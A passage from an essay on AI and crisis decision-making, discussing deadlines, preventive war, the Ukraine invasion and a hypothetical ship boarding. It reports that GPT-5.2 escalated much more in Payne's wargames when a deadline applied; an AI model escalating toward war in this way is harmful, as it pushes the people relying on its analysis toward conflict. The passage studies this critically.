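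More time doesn't help if one side has already decided that no acceptable deal will prevent war. The United States saw months in advance that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine and had time to send the CIA director to Moscow, but Russia still invaded.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 escalated much more when there was a deadline. The deadline meant that a side that was behind would soon lose for good, which resembles the fear of decline behind preventive wars. It did not give the model less time to think, so the result doesn't show that time pressure makes AI more dangerous. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

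Leaders can also choose how to use the time that AI saves. If analysis that once took ten hours now takes one, they can spend the other nine checking it or act nine hours earlier. A government that expects to lose its weapons if it waits has a strong reason to act earlier, while one with a secure second-strike capability can take the time to check. The officers planning to board the Chinese ship probably had time to check too. A cargo ship covers only about 30 kilometres an hour, so unless this one was about to reach port, they could have spent another day examining the evidence before any aircraft took off.
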